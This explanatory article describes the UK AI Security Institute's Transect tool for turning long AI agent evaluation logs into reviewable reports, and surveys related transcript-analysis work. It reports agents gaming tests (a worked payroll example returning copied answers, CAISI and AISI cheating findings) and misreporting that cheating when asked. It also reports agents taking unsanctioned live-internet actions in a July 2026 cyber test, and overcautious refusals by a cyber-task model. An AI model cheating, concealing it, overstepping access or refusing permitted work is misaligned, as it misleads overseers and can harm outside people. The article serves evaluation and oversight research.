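# Transect: the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool for understanding long AI agent evaluations

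## What is Transect, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Transect is an open-source Python package that turns the record of a long AI agent test into an interactive report. The report's timeline shows what the agent was doing at each point, how much text it was processing, when it handed work to other agents and when a person stepped in. A reviewer can go from any item on the timeline to the passage of the record it is based on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, released the package on 7 October 2026.

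AISI's Science of Evaluations team developed Transect with support from Meridian Labs, which Anthropic describes as an AI evaluation nonprofit. The fullest account of the tool is the paper *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), whose technical appendix describes version 0.2.0. Toby Pilditch, Konstantinos Voudouris and Cozmin Ududec of AISI wrote the paper with Alexandra Abbas of Meridian Labs. The code is in a public GitHub repository, but the paper doesn't specify a licence. As of early December 2026, there was no readily available evidence of a later version, use outside AISI or published criticism.

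According to AISI's post on the release, also called *Transect* (2026), the tool is meant to help evaluators see which approaches an agent tried, where it got stuck and how the test setup shaped its work. A final score reveals little of this, and working it out from the full record takes time and expert knowledge.

### The parts of an agent run

By itself, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when someone gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. It describes the tools to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages the text the model receives. An agent evaluation gives an agent a task and scores the outcome.

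Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can fix payroll software that miscalculates tax. The evaluator writes a prompt, puts the code on an isolated computer and withholds the tests that will determine the score. The task, together with its prompt and setup, is called a sample, and each attempt at it is called an epoch.

In its first output, the agent says it will run the program's own tests. The output ends with a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command. The harness runs the command and returns a tool response listing 14 failures. Each model output counts as one turn. Evaluators measure the amount of text in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each a short word or a piece of a longer one.

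At turn 30, the agent splits the job, asking one sub-agent to read up on the tax rules and another to go through the code's history. The agent that hands out the work is called the orchestrator. Each sub-agent runs in its own loop with its own instructions and reports back when it finishes.

By turn 120 the orchestrator has gathered nearly as much text as the model can take in at once, so the harness has the model write a summary to replace the older messages, a step called context compaction. The summary leaves out a repair that had already failed, and the orchestrator spends the next 20 turns trying it again. At turn 150 it finds a file of expected answers that the evaluator forgot to delete, and it writes code that just returns those answers. The code passes the hidden tests, and the run gets full marks.

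The transcript records the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tool responses. Someone who sees only the score will believe that the model can repair payroll software, and would have to read the transcript as far as turn 150 to find out otherwise. The evaluator might instead ask a second language model, called a judge, to label each stretch of the transcript as, say, reading, repairing or testing. The judge might well label turn 150 as repairing, because the agent edited the program and the tests passed. The evaluator would then miss what they most needed to know, which is that the score is misleading.

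A Transect report on this run would show the evaluator the compaction, the two sub-agents and the judge's labels against the same numbered turns. If the sudden success seemed odd, the evaluator could read the turns just before it.

### Inspect AI and Inspect Scout

Transect does not run evaluations, and it relies on older software for much of its work on transcripts. AISI open-sourced Inspect AI (or Inspect), its framework for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the samples, each with an input and either a target answer or grading guidance. Solvers get a result from the model, using anything from a single call to a full agent harness. Scorers grade the result. Inspect also logs each evaluation, and researchers can open the log in a viewer.

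Other evaluators have also adopted the Inspect framework. METR, an independent group, has built its own platform on top of it, and Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework in favour of Inspect after a three-month trial. Inspect's adoption affects how many evaluators could easily use Transect, because version 0.2.0 reads only Inspect logs and exports from the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Anyone with transcripts in another format has to write an adapter first.

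Inspect Scout loads transcripts after a run and applies scanners to them. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a scanner as a function that takes a particular input from a transcript and turns it into a legible result. AISI built Scout with Meridian Labs, where Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder, and the US standards agency NIST worked with the developers on the design of some features.

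One example scanner in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation uses a language model to judge whether a badly configured environment kept the agent from completing its task. Another searches the agent's messages for words such as "password" and "secret", which doesn't require a model. Scout can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, stores the results as tables and lets researchers compare a scanner's results with human labels.

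So an evaluator could already have asked most of the separate questions about the payroll run. One scanner could list the compactions, and another could look for signs of cheating. But the evaluator would then have had to fit the answers together. Transect does this by placing the output of several scanners on one sequence of turns and building a report from it, in a five-stage pipeline that begins with reading in the log. The evaluator also writes a reusable configuration, which Pilditch and colleagues call a Spec, once for a whole family of related evaluations. It describes what the task involves and lists the activity labels the judges may choose from.

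### The observability envelope and the pressures on it

Pilditch and colleagues describe the underlying problem using their term "observability envelope", the range of things an evaluator can reliably see or infer about an agent from an evaluation. It covers what the agent can do under the test conditions, how dependably it does it, where and how it fails, and what it is disposed to do. The size of the envelope depends on the harness, the methods of analysis and the people interpreting the evidence as well as the transcript, so an evaluator does not automatically learn more from a longer transcript.

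They claim that the envelope is narrowing, and they point to three changes in how evaluators test the strongest models. Fixed benchmarks no longer separate these models well, so evaluators have moved to open-ended tasks in which an agent may produce millions or sometimes billions of tokens. New models also arrive more often, which leaves less time to examine each one. Finally, test results can depend heavily on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes measured capability, which gives evaluators a reason to allow longer runs.

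The paper gives no way to measure the envelope, so the narrowing is an inference that depends entirely on the four pressures it describes.

The first problem is that a final score doesn't show what happened during a run, including discarded strategies, changes of course, recoveries from error and any attempts to game the test. The payroll agent got full marks even though it had wasted a stretch of work and copied a set of answers. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless someone catches it, a successful cheat counts towards the pass rate.

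Reading the transcripts would solve this if there were enough readers. In October 2025, AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. A year later, Pilditch and colleagues describe a reviewer having to read hundreds or thousands of pages of agent activity. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reported 21,730 agent runs with logs totalling 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. The single run analysed in the Transect paper generated almost 13 million tokens, although the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of token. Several agents working in parallel can produce even more text in the same time.

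Evaluators are short of expertise as well as time. A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad decision and connect events that are far apart, such as a compaction at turn 120 and a pointless repetition 15 turns later. Evaluators also cannot count on noticing serious misbehaviour as it happens. When agents in an AISI cyber test acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, unusual data leaving the institute's research systems alerted its security team, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

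Transect is designed to address these two problems: a single run is hard to understand, and reviewers have limited attention. It gives the reviewer an overview first, then a way to check it. The paper does not establish that this solves either problem, because it contains no controlled estimate of the time a reviewer saves or of the findings a reviewer would otherwise miss.

Using a language model as a judge can make up for a lack of human readers, but Pilditch and colleagues see a second problem with this approach. Whoever sets up the judge must choose the model, the wording of the categories, the unit to label (a tool call, a passage of reasoning, a chain of actions) and the statistics to run on the labels. Each choice may be defensible, yet two careful analysts could still draw different findings from the same transcript. A judge's stated confidence can also be too high, and its output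 is more text for someone to interpret. The researchers warn that using such tools carelessly ends up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

Much of Transect's design responds to this worry. The package records which judges gave which labels and the category definitions they used, and it links the labels to their source turns. A label can still be wrong, but a second evaluator can see how it came about and disagree with it.

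The third pressure is the small number of repetitions. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can afford only a few for each agent and setup, and luck has a large influence on the results. If the payroll agent passed three attempts out of four, the observed pass rate would be 75%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, would run from about 30% to 95%. An evaluator could hardly tell a poor agent from an excellent one on that result. A system of many agents tends to make this worse, because each run uses more computing and a fixed budget pays for fewer of them.

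Transect does not solve this. Its tables make it easier to compare existing runs, but labelling a thousand turns from one run still provides evidence about only that run. The problem has to be addressed through the evaluation's design and statistics, for which AISI has other tools. One of them, optstop, continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

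The last of the four is uncertainty over whether the model or the setup caused a result. An agent's score depends on the harness, permissions, time limit and token budget as well as the model. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) gives a clear example, found using Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts. GPT-5.1 Codex scored below the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks, but it also ran out of time in 49% of its runs, against 29% for the older model. On tasks where neither model timed out, it scored 7 percentage points higher. Because this comparison excludes the tasks on which time ran short, it does not establish which model is better, but it does show that the original gap was poor evidence of weaker ability.

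A Transect report can help separate the model's contribution to an agent's behaviour from the setup's. It may show, for instance, that an agent changed direction just after a compaction, or that it waited a long time for a human operator to grant permissions. Delegation makes the two contributions harder to separate, because the harness's rules for creating and coordinating sub-agents are part of the setup too. Events that are close together on a timeline also need not be cause and effect, and Pilditch and colleagues accept that separating the contributions takes further evidence. For the payroll agent, that would mean rerunning the task several times with only the compaction changed, and checking whether the failed repair still recurred.

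## Why do evaluators read transcripts as well as scores?

A pass rate counts all failures the same, whether the agent worked hard and got the wrong answer, refused to start, or had broken tools. A pass can also mislead, as the payroll agent's did. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to look at what the agent did. Since late 2025, several groups have published what they found by doing this.

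### Refusals in AISI's cyber tests

In October 2025, AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own cyber tests. Nine models had each made 10 attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a system or takes a program apart to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and are numbered from oldest to newest, so B5 is newer than B4. Every agent had five tools, including one for submitting flags, and could make unlimited guesses. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, ran out of room for more text or used 2.5 million tokens.

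The results looked good on pass rates alone. Newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in 10 attempts.

The researchers then read some failed transcripts from ten of the tasks and used what they noticed to decide what to count across more transcripts. The most serious fault showed up in transcript length. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were some form of apology and refusal, usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In at least 30% of those attempts it hadn't engaged with the task, so its pass rate was a poor guide to what it could do. Even B5, one of the two top scorers, had a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

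Other models gave up gradually. As an attempt went on, A1, B2 and B3 tended to write longer messages and call fewer tools. They would declare the task impossible, ask for help from a user even though there was none, or summarise their progress and stop. On ten tasks that no model solved, between 20% and 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained something of this kind.

Some of the trouble came from how the models interacted with the harness, which expected a tool call in every message. B1, B2 and B3 omitted the tool call more than a quarter of the time. Each time, the harness sent a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's context. AISI thought rewording the prompts might help. If so, part of those low scores reflects the setup. A3 and A4 hardly used their step-by-step reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high.

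The study doesn't show how much any of this lowered the scores. AISI did not fix the refusals and rerun the tasks, and said only that B4 might have done much better without them. Message counts and keyword searches are enough to establish B4's refusals, but the figures on giving up are less certain because they come from a language model, GPT-4.1, which read one message at a time and whose answers the researchers only spot-checked.

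They also used GPT-4.1 on only a small part of the data. Asking it one question about each of 90 long transcripts cost about £30. At that rate, covering all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100, or somewhat less because successful attempts tend to be shorter.

### Timeouts on Terminal-Bench

B4's refusals were easy to count once someone had spotted them. Explaining why one model scores below another is harder, and Transluce's comparison of GPT-5.1 Codex with GPT-5 Codex shows how far transcripts can take an evaluator. On the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks in question, the newer model scored 36.9% and the older one 43.4%. When Transluce ran the benchmark itself, the gap was wider, at 11.4 percentage points. (Both scores are now history. Terminal-Bench lists Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8% on version 2.1.)

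For each task that only one of the two models solved, Transluce had a language model compare a failed run with a successful one and write a paragraph on what went wrong. The researchers looked for patterns across these paragraphs, then checked the main pattern by counting. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file as it wrote to it, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time waiting for something slow, such as a training run or a large software installation. The benchmark's prompt doesn't mention a time limit, so the agent had no warning that a slow method could make it fail the task.

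The newer model timed out far more often. Transluce says timeouts are probably the cause of the gap, but the higher rate doesn't show that they explain all of it. The newer model's lead on tasks without timeouts is also weak evidence, because excluding every task with a timeout removes the failures typical of GPT-5.1 Codex and keeps those typical of GPT-5 Codex.

Suppose two models solve the same number of tasks, and each solves 10 that the other fails. One model is slow and failed its 10 by running out of time, while the other is careless and failed its 10 through coding errors. If an analyst drops every task with a timeout, the slow model's 10 failures disappear but the careless model's 10 remain, so the slow model appears to be 10 tasks ahead.

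Transluce could test its explanation by giving both models more time and seeing whether the gap closes. Stating the time limit in the prompt would instead test whether GPT-5.1 Codex can choose a quicker method when it knows it has to. Neither result would settle which model is better for a particular job. A company that needs an answer in ten minutes has good reason to count a timeout as a failure, but if the agent will have all night, you can't tell much from a timeout in the test about how it will do.

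### Searching old transcripts for cheating

Refusals and timeouts can make a model look weaker than it is, and cheating can make it look stronger. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published the results of a search for cheating in its past evaluations. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator means to measure and how the task works in practice. Either the agent gets hold of the solution, or it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended work. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

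CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using language models to look for cheating because there were far too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI gave the models each transcript along with the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Several models rated each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

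Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman found it in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the rates for the two kinds of cheating were 0.1% and 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. These are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

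If 0.3% of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer who spot-checks 100 at random has about a 74% chance of seeing none. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with judges that flag too much, because a person can discard false alarms but won't see cases the judges miss. CAISI found that its judges were much more reliable when they were given the intended solution.

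CAISI's own instructions were partly at fault. It had sometimes failed to tell agents that a method was off limits, and had sometimes banned things it actually considered reasonable. After it rewrote the rules, its judges raised fewer false alarms.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative to reading its transcript. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when models were asked about cheating they had attempted in AISI's cyber tests, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, though reviewers can only check for the kinds of cheating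 they can recognise.

### Seven steps for building a scanner

These groups had each worked out their own way of searching transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, turned that experience into a common method. The paper illustrates the method with a scanner for refusals, built with Inspect Scout after some agents had done surprisingly badly on capture-the-flag tasks.

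1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. Prepare the transcripts. They removed incomplete runs and put the remaining records into a consistent format.
3. Explore them, starting by hand. In low-scoring runs, they saw agents call a step too dangerous or stop halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used different words.
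4. Refine the question. "Can we trust these scores?" became a question about refusals, with a description of what direct and indirect refusals look like.
5. Develop the scanner. A language model reads the whole transcript and chooses one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or critical refusal (never attempting it). It has to read to the end because some agents refuse at first and then comply.
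6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to run the refused tasks again or to compare refusal rates between models.

In early trials of the fifth step, the scanning model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers had to make clear in the prompt that its job was to assess someone else's work.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 25% of the transcripts. On whether the agent had refused at all, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1, which means it caught nearly every refusal and raised very few false alarms. It chose the correct one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. While going through the results, the researchers noticed agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to cover this and ran the scanner again.

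Even a scanner that agreed almost perfectly with its human labels had a category that needed fixing, and people found this only because they kept reading transcripts. The 0.998 score deserves little weight. It predates the change of definition, and Dubois and colleagues give no score for the revised scanner. Some of their details also conflict. They name GPT-5 as the scanning model but report the score for Sonnet 4, and they describe a collection of 1,247 transcripts, a quarter of which would be about 312, but say they validated on 400. Refusals are also among the easier behaviours to recognise. The example shows the order of work, but it is weak evidence of how well a scanner would do on a subtler behaviour.

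### What an evaluator may conclude from the labels

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a score can mislead. The score may misstate the ability the evaluator set out to measure, which is a failure of internal validity. The ability may be real but not carry over to everyday use, which is a failure of external validity. Or the agent may have done something dangerous on the way to a good result.

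Their first principle is to decide which of these to investigate, because that determines how much proof the evaluator needs. Someone checking whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases, so the scanner should miss as little as possible and people can remove the false alarms. Someone who claims that a behaviour makes success more likely has to keep both missed cases and false alarms low.

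The second principle is to make sure the transcript contains the information needed to answer the question. Nobody can judge whether an agent broke the rules without seeing the rules it was given. The third is to write explicit criteria for each label and test the results against human labels, if possible on transcripts that weren't used to write the criteria. The refusal example falls short here because it used the same labelled transcripts to revise the scanner and to check it again.

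Under the fourth principle, the evaluator compares the labels with the outcomes. If cheating occurs almost entirely in failed runs, it has done little to inflate the score. The evaluator can then calculate a risk ratio, the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. If agents pass 30% of runs with a context compaction and 60% of runs without one, the ratio is 0.5. But harder tasks take longer and so lead to more compactions, which could produce the same ratio even if compaction did no harm. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

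They tried the principles on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The score is the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to solve five times out of five. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed, with ambiguous instructions, faulty data or grading, or an answer key that broke the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

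The two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so nearly all of the rise comes from dropping tasks that hardly any agent could pass reliably. This is good evidence that the original score was too low. But the corrected score may be too high, because the automated part of the search covered only failed runs and would have missed any flaw that let an agent pass when it shouldn't have. In a separate review, Amazon researchers reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, which suggests that most of the flaws are real.

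The transcripts also showed a difference between two agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a customer pressed it to break the policy. That comparison is based on 13 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues respond to three objections to reading transcripts. One is that evaluators should build better tests instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and CAISI's experience supports this, since it had to search transcripts to learn which loopholes to close. Another objection is that a success should count however the agent achieved it. They reply that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut that worked in the test may not exist.

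The last objection, and the hardest to dismiss, is that language-model judges also make mistakes, so someone has to check them, and the money might be better spent on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting a particular behaviour in a passage of text is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that a judge reads a run only a few times while the agent has to process its growing record at every step. That seems right for a single question. But AISI paid separately for each question it asked about its transcripts, and an evaluator who doesn't yet know what to ask may need many questions. Several of the group also work for organisations that make transcript tools, including Transluce, Apollo Research and Meridian Labs, so they have a stake in the answer.

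### The July 2026 incident

All of these methods depend on someone deciding to look at the transcripts. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI first learned of this on the morning of 28 July from a network alert, which came from monitoring it had not designed to watch the evaluation. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

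The agents' activity was recorded, but nobody noticed it before the alarm. Better software for reading finished transcripts might not have helped, because it cannot stop a run in progress. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens.

AISI then had to find out whether it had missed anything similar before. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need about four months to review them.

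The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a far larger search, in which Anthropic looked for evaluations where its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company found four, one of which had taken place in January and went unnoticed until August. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged only one transcript in every million would have produced about 480 false alarms, and someone would have had to check each of them to find the four real cases.

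## How does Transect turn a transcript into a report?

Transect works only on finished runs. It takes a single run, or several attempts at the same task, and presents many kinds of information about them in one report. CAISI and Anthropic instead searched large numbers of transcripts for one kind of behaviour.

To start an analysis, the evaluator calls the Python function `transect()` with the logs, the Spec and settings such as which models will act as judges. Pilditch and colleagues divide the work that follows into five stages.

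| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Logs in a supported format | Transcripts of the agent and its sub-agents |
| Select | The transcripts and a choice of sample and epochs | The attempts to analyse |
| Scan | The chosen attempts, the Spec and the settings | Scanner results, saved to disk |
| Store | The saved results | Tables of activities, events, token use and audit information |
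| Render | The tables and the original transcripts | An HTML report for each epoch |

Transect makes no model calls unless the evaluator names judge models. Without judges, the report contains the recorded facts but no activity labels, so an evaluator can take a first look at a run before paying for judges. The function still needs a Spec.

### From log to numbered turns

Transect accepts `.eval` files from Inspect and JSONL exports from OpenClaw. JSONL is a text format with one record per line. Transect converts both into Inspect Scout's transcript format, so the same scanners work on either. OpenClaw's exports are cumulative, so a later file can repeat content from an earlier one. The importer removes the duplicates, then pieces together the messages, tool activity and sub-agent activity.

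Scout can also import transcripts from LangSmith, W&B Weave, Claude Code and several other systems, according to Meridian Labs, but Transect's documented inputs don't include these. Scout's importers might make an adapter easier to write, though nobody has shown this. Converting a log can't restore anything the harness failed to record, so if an export has no token counts for the sub-agents, the report won't have them either.

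During this stage, Transect numbers the turns. It counts every recorded model output in transcript order, including those of sub-agents, and gives each agent its own lane on the timeline. Everything else in the report refers to these numbers. (The charts in the paper's case study number only the orchestrator's outputs.)

The numbers show the order of events in the converted transcript, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. Suppose the payroll orchestrator launches its two sub-agents at turn 30, and they work at the same time, producing 20 outputs each. Transect might number the first one's outputs 31 to 50 and the second's 51 to 70. On the timeline, the second sub-agent would seem to start after the first had finished, and a reviewer might wrongly criticise the orchestrator for not running them in parallel.

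Elapsed time is also missing. Turns 71 and 72 appear next to each other whether the agent paused for two seconds or waited two hours for software to install. A reviewer looking into timeouts like those on Terminal-Bench would have to get the timing from the original log, if the log recorded it.

Next, the evaluator selects what to analyse. Each analysis covers only one sample, so the evaluator has to choose if the logs contain more. They can then include one, several or all of its epochs. By default, Transect picks a single attempt, successful if possible, so an evaluator interested in failures needs to ask for them. If the evaluator selects all four attempts at the payroll task, Transect applies the same scanners to each and produces four reports, but keeps the results in one set of tables.

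### What the structural scanners extract

Transect's four built-in structural scanners collect facts from the log without calling a language model. Two more scanners use judges, one to divide the run into labelled phases and the other to label the work given to each sub-agent.

`token_timeline` collects the token counts for each turn, the number of tool calls and the lane of the agent that made them. It also finds the sub-agents' tool activity so it can be shown on the report's timeline.

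`context_flush` finds context compactions and, if the log records them, the sizes of the context before and after. For Inspect logs, it also tries to recover the prompt for the summary and any warning the agent received before the compaction. In the payroll run, the orchestrator's repeated repair is partly due to the harness if that prompt didn't include an instruction to list failed attempts, and more likely due to the model if it did.

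Some harnesses shorten the context without logging the compaction. When Transect builds its tables, it can infer possible compactions from a sudden drop in context size and keeps them separate from recorded ones. A drop could have another cause, so a reviewer should check the transcript before treating an inferred compaction as real.

`human_intervention` extracts three kinds of human input: messages sent during the run, answers to questions the agent asked, and decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. It takes the tool call decisions from the records of Inspect's built-in human approval system. Transect places a message at the first turn whose recorded input includes it, so the reviewer can see when the message reached the model. The operator may have sent it earlier, while the agent was running a long command. If the log doesn't show which input contained the message, Transect estimates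 the position from the order of events. The scanner relies on the log to mark which messages came from a person.

`eval_setup` collects the system and task prompts, the agent and task settings, and other details from the log. A reviewer who suspects cheating would probably want to read these first to see what the prompt allowed.

These scanners are less open to dispute than a judge because they don't interpret behaviour. They can still be wrong if the log is incomplete or the code has a bug, and rerunning them would repeat the mistake.

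AISI's *Scanners*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that scanners write their results to a separate directory beside the evaluation log. An evaluator with a new question can therefore scan old transcripts months later without changing the log or rerunning the agent.

### Four ways to count tokens

An agent's token count depends on how you count text the model receives more than once. At each turn, the harness typically resends the conversation so far along with anything new. Many model providers keep a prompt cache so they don't have to process all of it again. A cache write stores text, and a cache read reuses it.

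Transect takes the token counts for input, output, cache writes and cache reads from the log. It assumes that the input count excludes both kinds of cache token and that the output count includes the model's reasoning. An importer for logs that count tokens differently has to convert the counts first.

Transect calculates four measures from these counts. Suppose the payroll orchestrator uses 2,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens, 3,000 cache-write tokens and 50,000 cache-read tokens in one turn, and its context at the previous turn was 54,000 tokens.

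| Measure | How Transect calculates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `context` | Input + cache writes + cache reads | 55,000 |
| `new_work` | Input + output + cache writes, with the writes capped at the growth in context | 4,000 |
| `billable` | Input + output + all cache writes | 6,000 |
| `turn_total` | Input + output + cache writes + cache reads | 56,000 |

`context` is the amount of text the model received, and a chart of it makes compactions easy to spot. `turn_total` is `context` plus the output, and may differ from the total in the log.

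`new_work` is meant to leave out repeated text. The orchestrator's context grew from 54,000 to 55,000 tokens, so Transect counts only 1,000 of the 3,000 cache-write tokens as new. The other 2,000 were probably already in the context, and the provider stored them again, for example because the old cache entry had expired. Adding the 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens to the 1,000 new cache-write tokens gives 4,000.

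If the context shrinks, as it does after a compaction, the cap falls to zero and none of that turn's cache writes count. On an agent's first turn, Transect treats the previous context as zero, so all the cache writes count. It tracks context separately for each agent, so a sub-agent's small context doesn't affect the orchestrator's calculation.

The cap applies only to cache writes. If the same turn ran on a service without a cache, all 55,000 tokens of context would count as ordinary input and `new_work` would be 56,000, 14 times as high as with caching. A comparison between two models could therefore reflect their providers' caching more than anything the agents did. Pilditch and colleagues say that comparisons between runs need compatible token accounting.

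The name `billable` is misleading, because this token count is a poor guide to the actual bill. It weights input, output and cache-write tokens equally, although providers may charge different rates for them. It also leaves out cache reads, which some providers charge for. If cache-read tokens cost a tenth as much as ordinary input tokens, the 50,000 in this example would cost as much as 5,000 input tokens.

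Logs sometimes lack usage figures. If the input figure is missing, or if input, output and cache use are all zero, Transect leaves the four measures blank. It treats any other missing figure as zero, so a total can be too low with no blank to show that a figure was missing.

### Reading the report

The report opens with the setup information, followed by the timeline. Each phase on the timeline has a card with its label, a short account of what happened and excerpts from the transcript. One of the judge models writes the account, and the reviewer can check it against the excerpts. If the log includes readable reasoning, the excerpt shows it above the agent's text.

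For the payroll run, a reviewer might start with the marker at turn 120, where the context shrinks. A long phase labelled "repairing" follows, then a sudden success. The card's account might be "The agent corrects the tax calculation and passes the tests", which sounds fine. But when the reviewer expands the excerpts around turn 150, they find the copied answers. The timeline helped the reviewer choose which few turns to read, but it didn't identify the cheating, and someone who read only the card would have missed it.

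The excerpts are part of the HTML file, so a tax expert could read the report without installing Inspect or Scout. If an excerpt is too short to settle a question, an optional link opens the full transcript in Scout's viewer, which must be running and have access to the original files. Transect also needs those files to include excerpts when it creates the report. Without them, it can still draw the timeline from saved results.

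A report can contain long passages from a sensitive test, so the evaluator can add a protective marking to the report's title and to banners at the top and bottom of the page. Reports have no marking by default. The evaluator can also reorder the sections.

A reliability audit near the end of the report shows how the judges reached their labels and how consistent they were. The last section lists how many transcripts each scanner completed, any errors it recorded and how much model use the scanning required. A scanner can complete every transcript without producing a usable label, so a full count doesn't prove that the analysis worked.

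### The tables behind the report

The report is one way to look at the results. The same information is available as pandas dataframes, the standard form for tables in Python, and evaluators can export them for their own analyses. The most important ones are these:

| Table | What one row describes | Fields for joining it |
|---|---|---|
| `token_timeline` | The token use of one turn | `turn` |
| `phase_turns` | The phase of one turn | `turn` |
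| `phases` | One phase, with its first and last turns | `phase_index` |
| `flushes` | One recorded or inferred compaction | `turn` |
| `interventions` | One human input | `turn` |
| `subagents` | One recorded run of a sub-agent | `agent_span_id` |
| `phase_turn_votes` | One judge's record for one turn | `turn`, `model`, `roll` |

Each of these tables also has a `transcript_id`, which identifies the attempt. In the votes table, `roll` numbers the repetitions when a model judges the same material more than once. Another table holds the category definitions, so anyone who receives the data can look up what "repairing" means.

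The evaluator could find how many tokens the payroll agent used on repairs by joining `token_timeline` to `phase_turns` by transcript and turn, keeping the rows labelled "repairing" and adding up `new_work`. The total depends on the judge's labels, so it would include the tokens used on the copied answers if the judge put those under "repairing". Even a correct total wouldn't show how good the work was, since an agent can use many tokens on a poor repair.

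This calculation is easy to get wrong. If the evaluator analysed four attempts together and joined the tables by turn alone, turn 120 of the first attempt would also match turn 120 of the other three. Using the sample's identifier wouldn't help, because all four attempts share it. Adding the votes table would also make the total five times too high if a judge labelled each turn five times, because each turn would then appear in five rows.

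When comparing phases between runs, the evaluator should match them by label instead of by number, because the third phase of one run might be testing and the third phase of another might be reading. This works only if both analyses used the same category definitions. If the evaluator has analysed one transcript twice with different settings, both analyses have the same transcript identifier, so the evaluator also needs to keep track of which scan each row came from.

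An empty label cell may mean that the scanner didn't run, that the call to the judge failed or that the judge refused to answer. Some tables have a status field to help tell these apart. An empty compactions table may mean that the agent had no compactions or that the harness didn't record them.

### Adding scanners and views

None of the built-in scanners looks for answer files. After finding one in the payroll run, the evaluator would probably want to check the other attempts, and Transect lets them add their own scanner to do so. A structural scanner could list each file the agent opened and mark the turns when it opened something outside the project folder. It would need no model calls, but it would work only if the log recorded the commands in enough detail. A judged scanner could ask a model whether the agent seemed to know that the file held the answers. Transect has a helper function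 that lets a custom judge use the same voting and record-keeping as the built-in ones.

To put the results into the report, the evaluator defines a "layer", which is either a scanner with a function that turns the scanner's output into a table, or an existing table. The layer can appear as a chart, a coloured band, a set of markers, a sortable table or a block of text. For any other display, the evaluator can write a function that draws a chart with Inspect Viz, the charting package Transect already uses.

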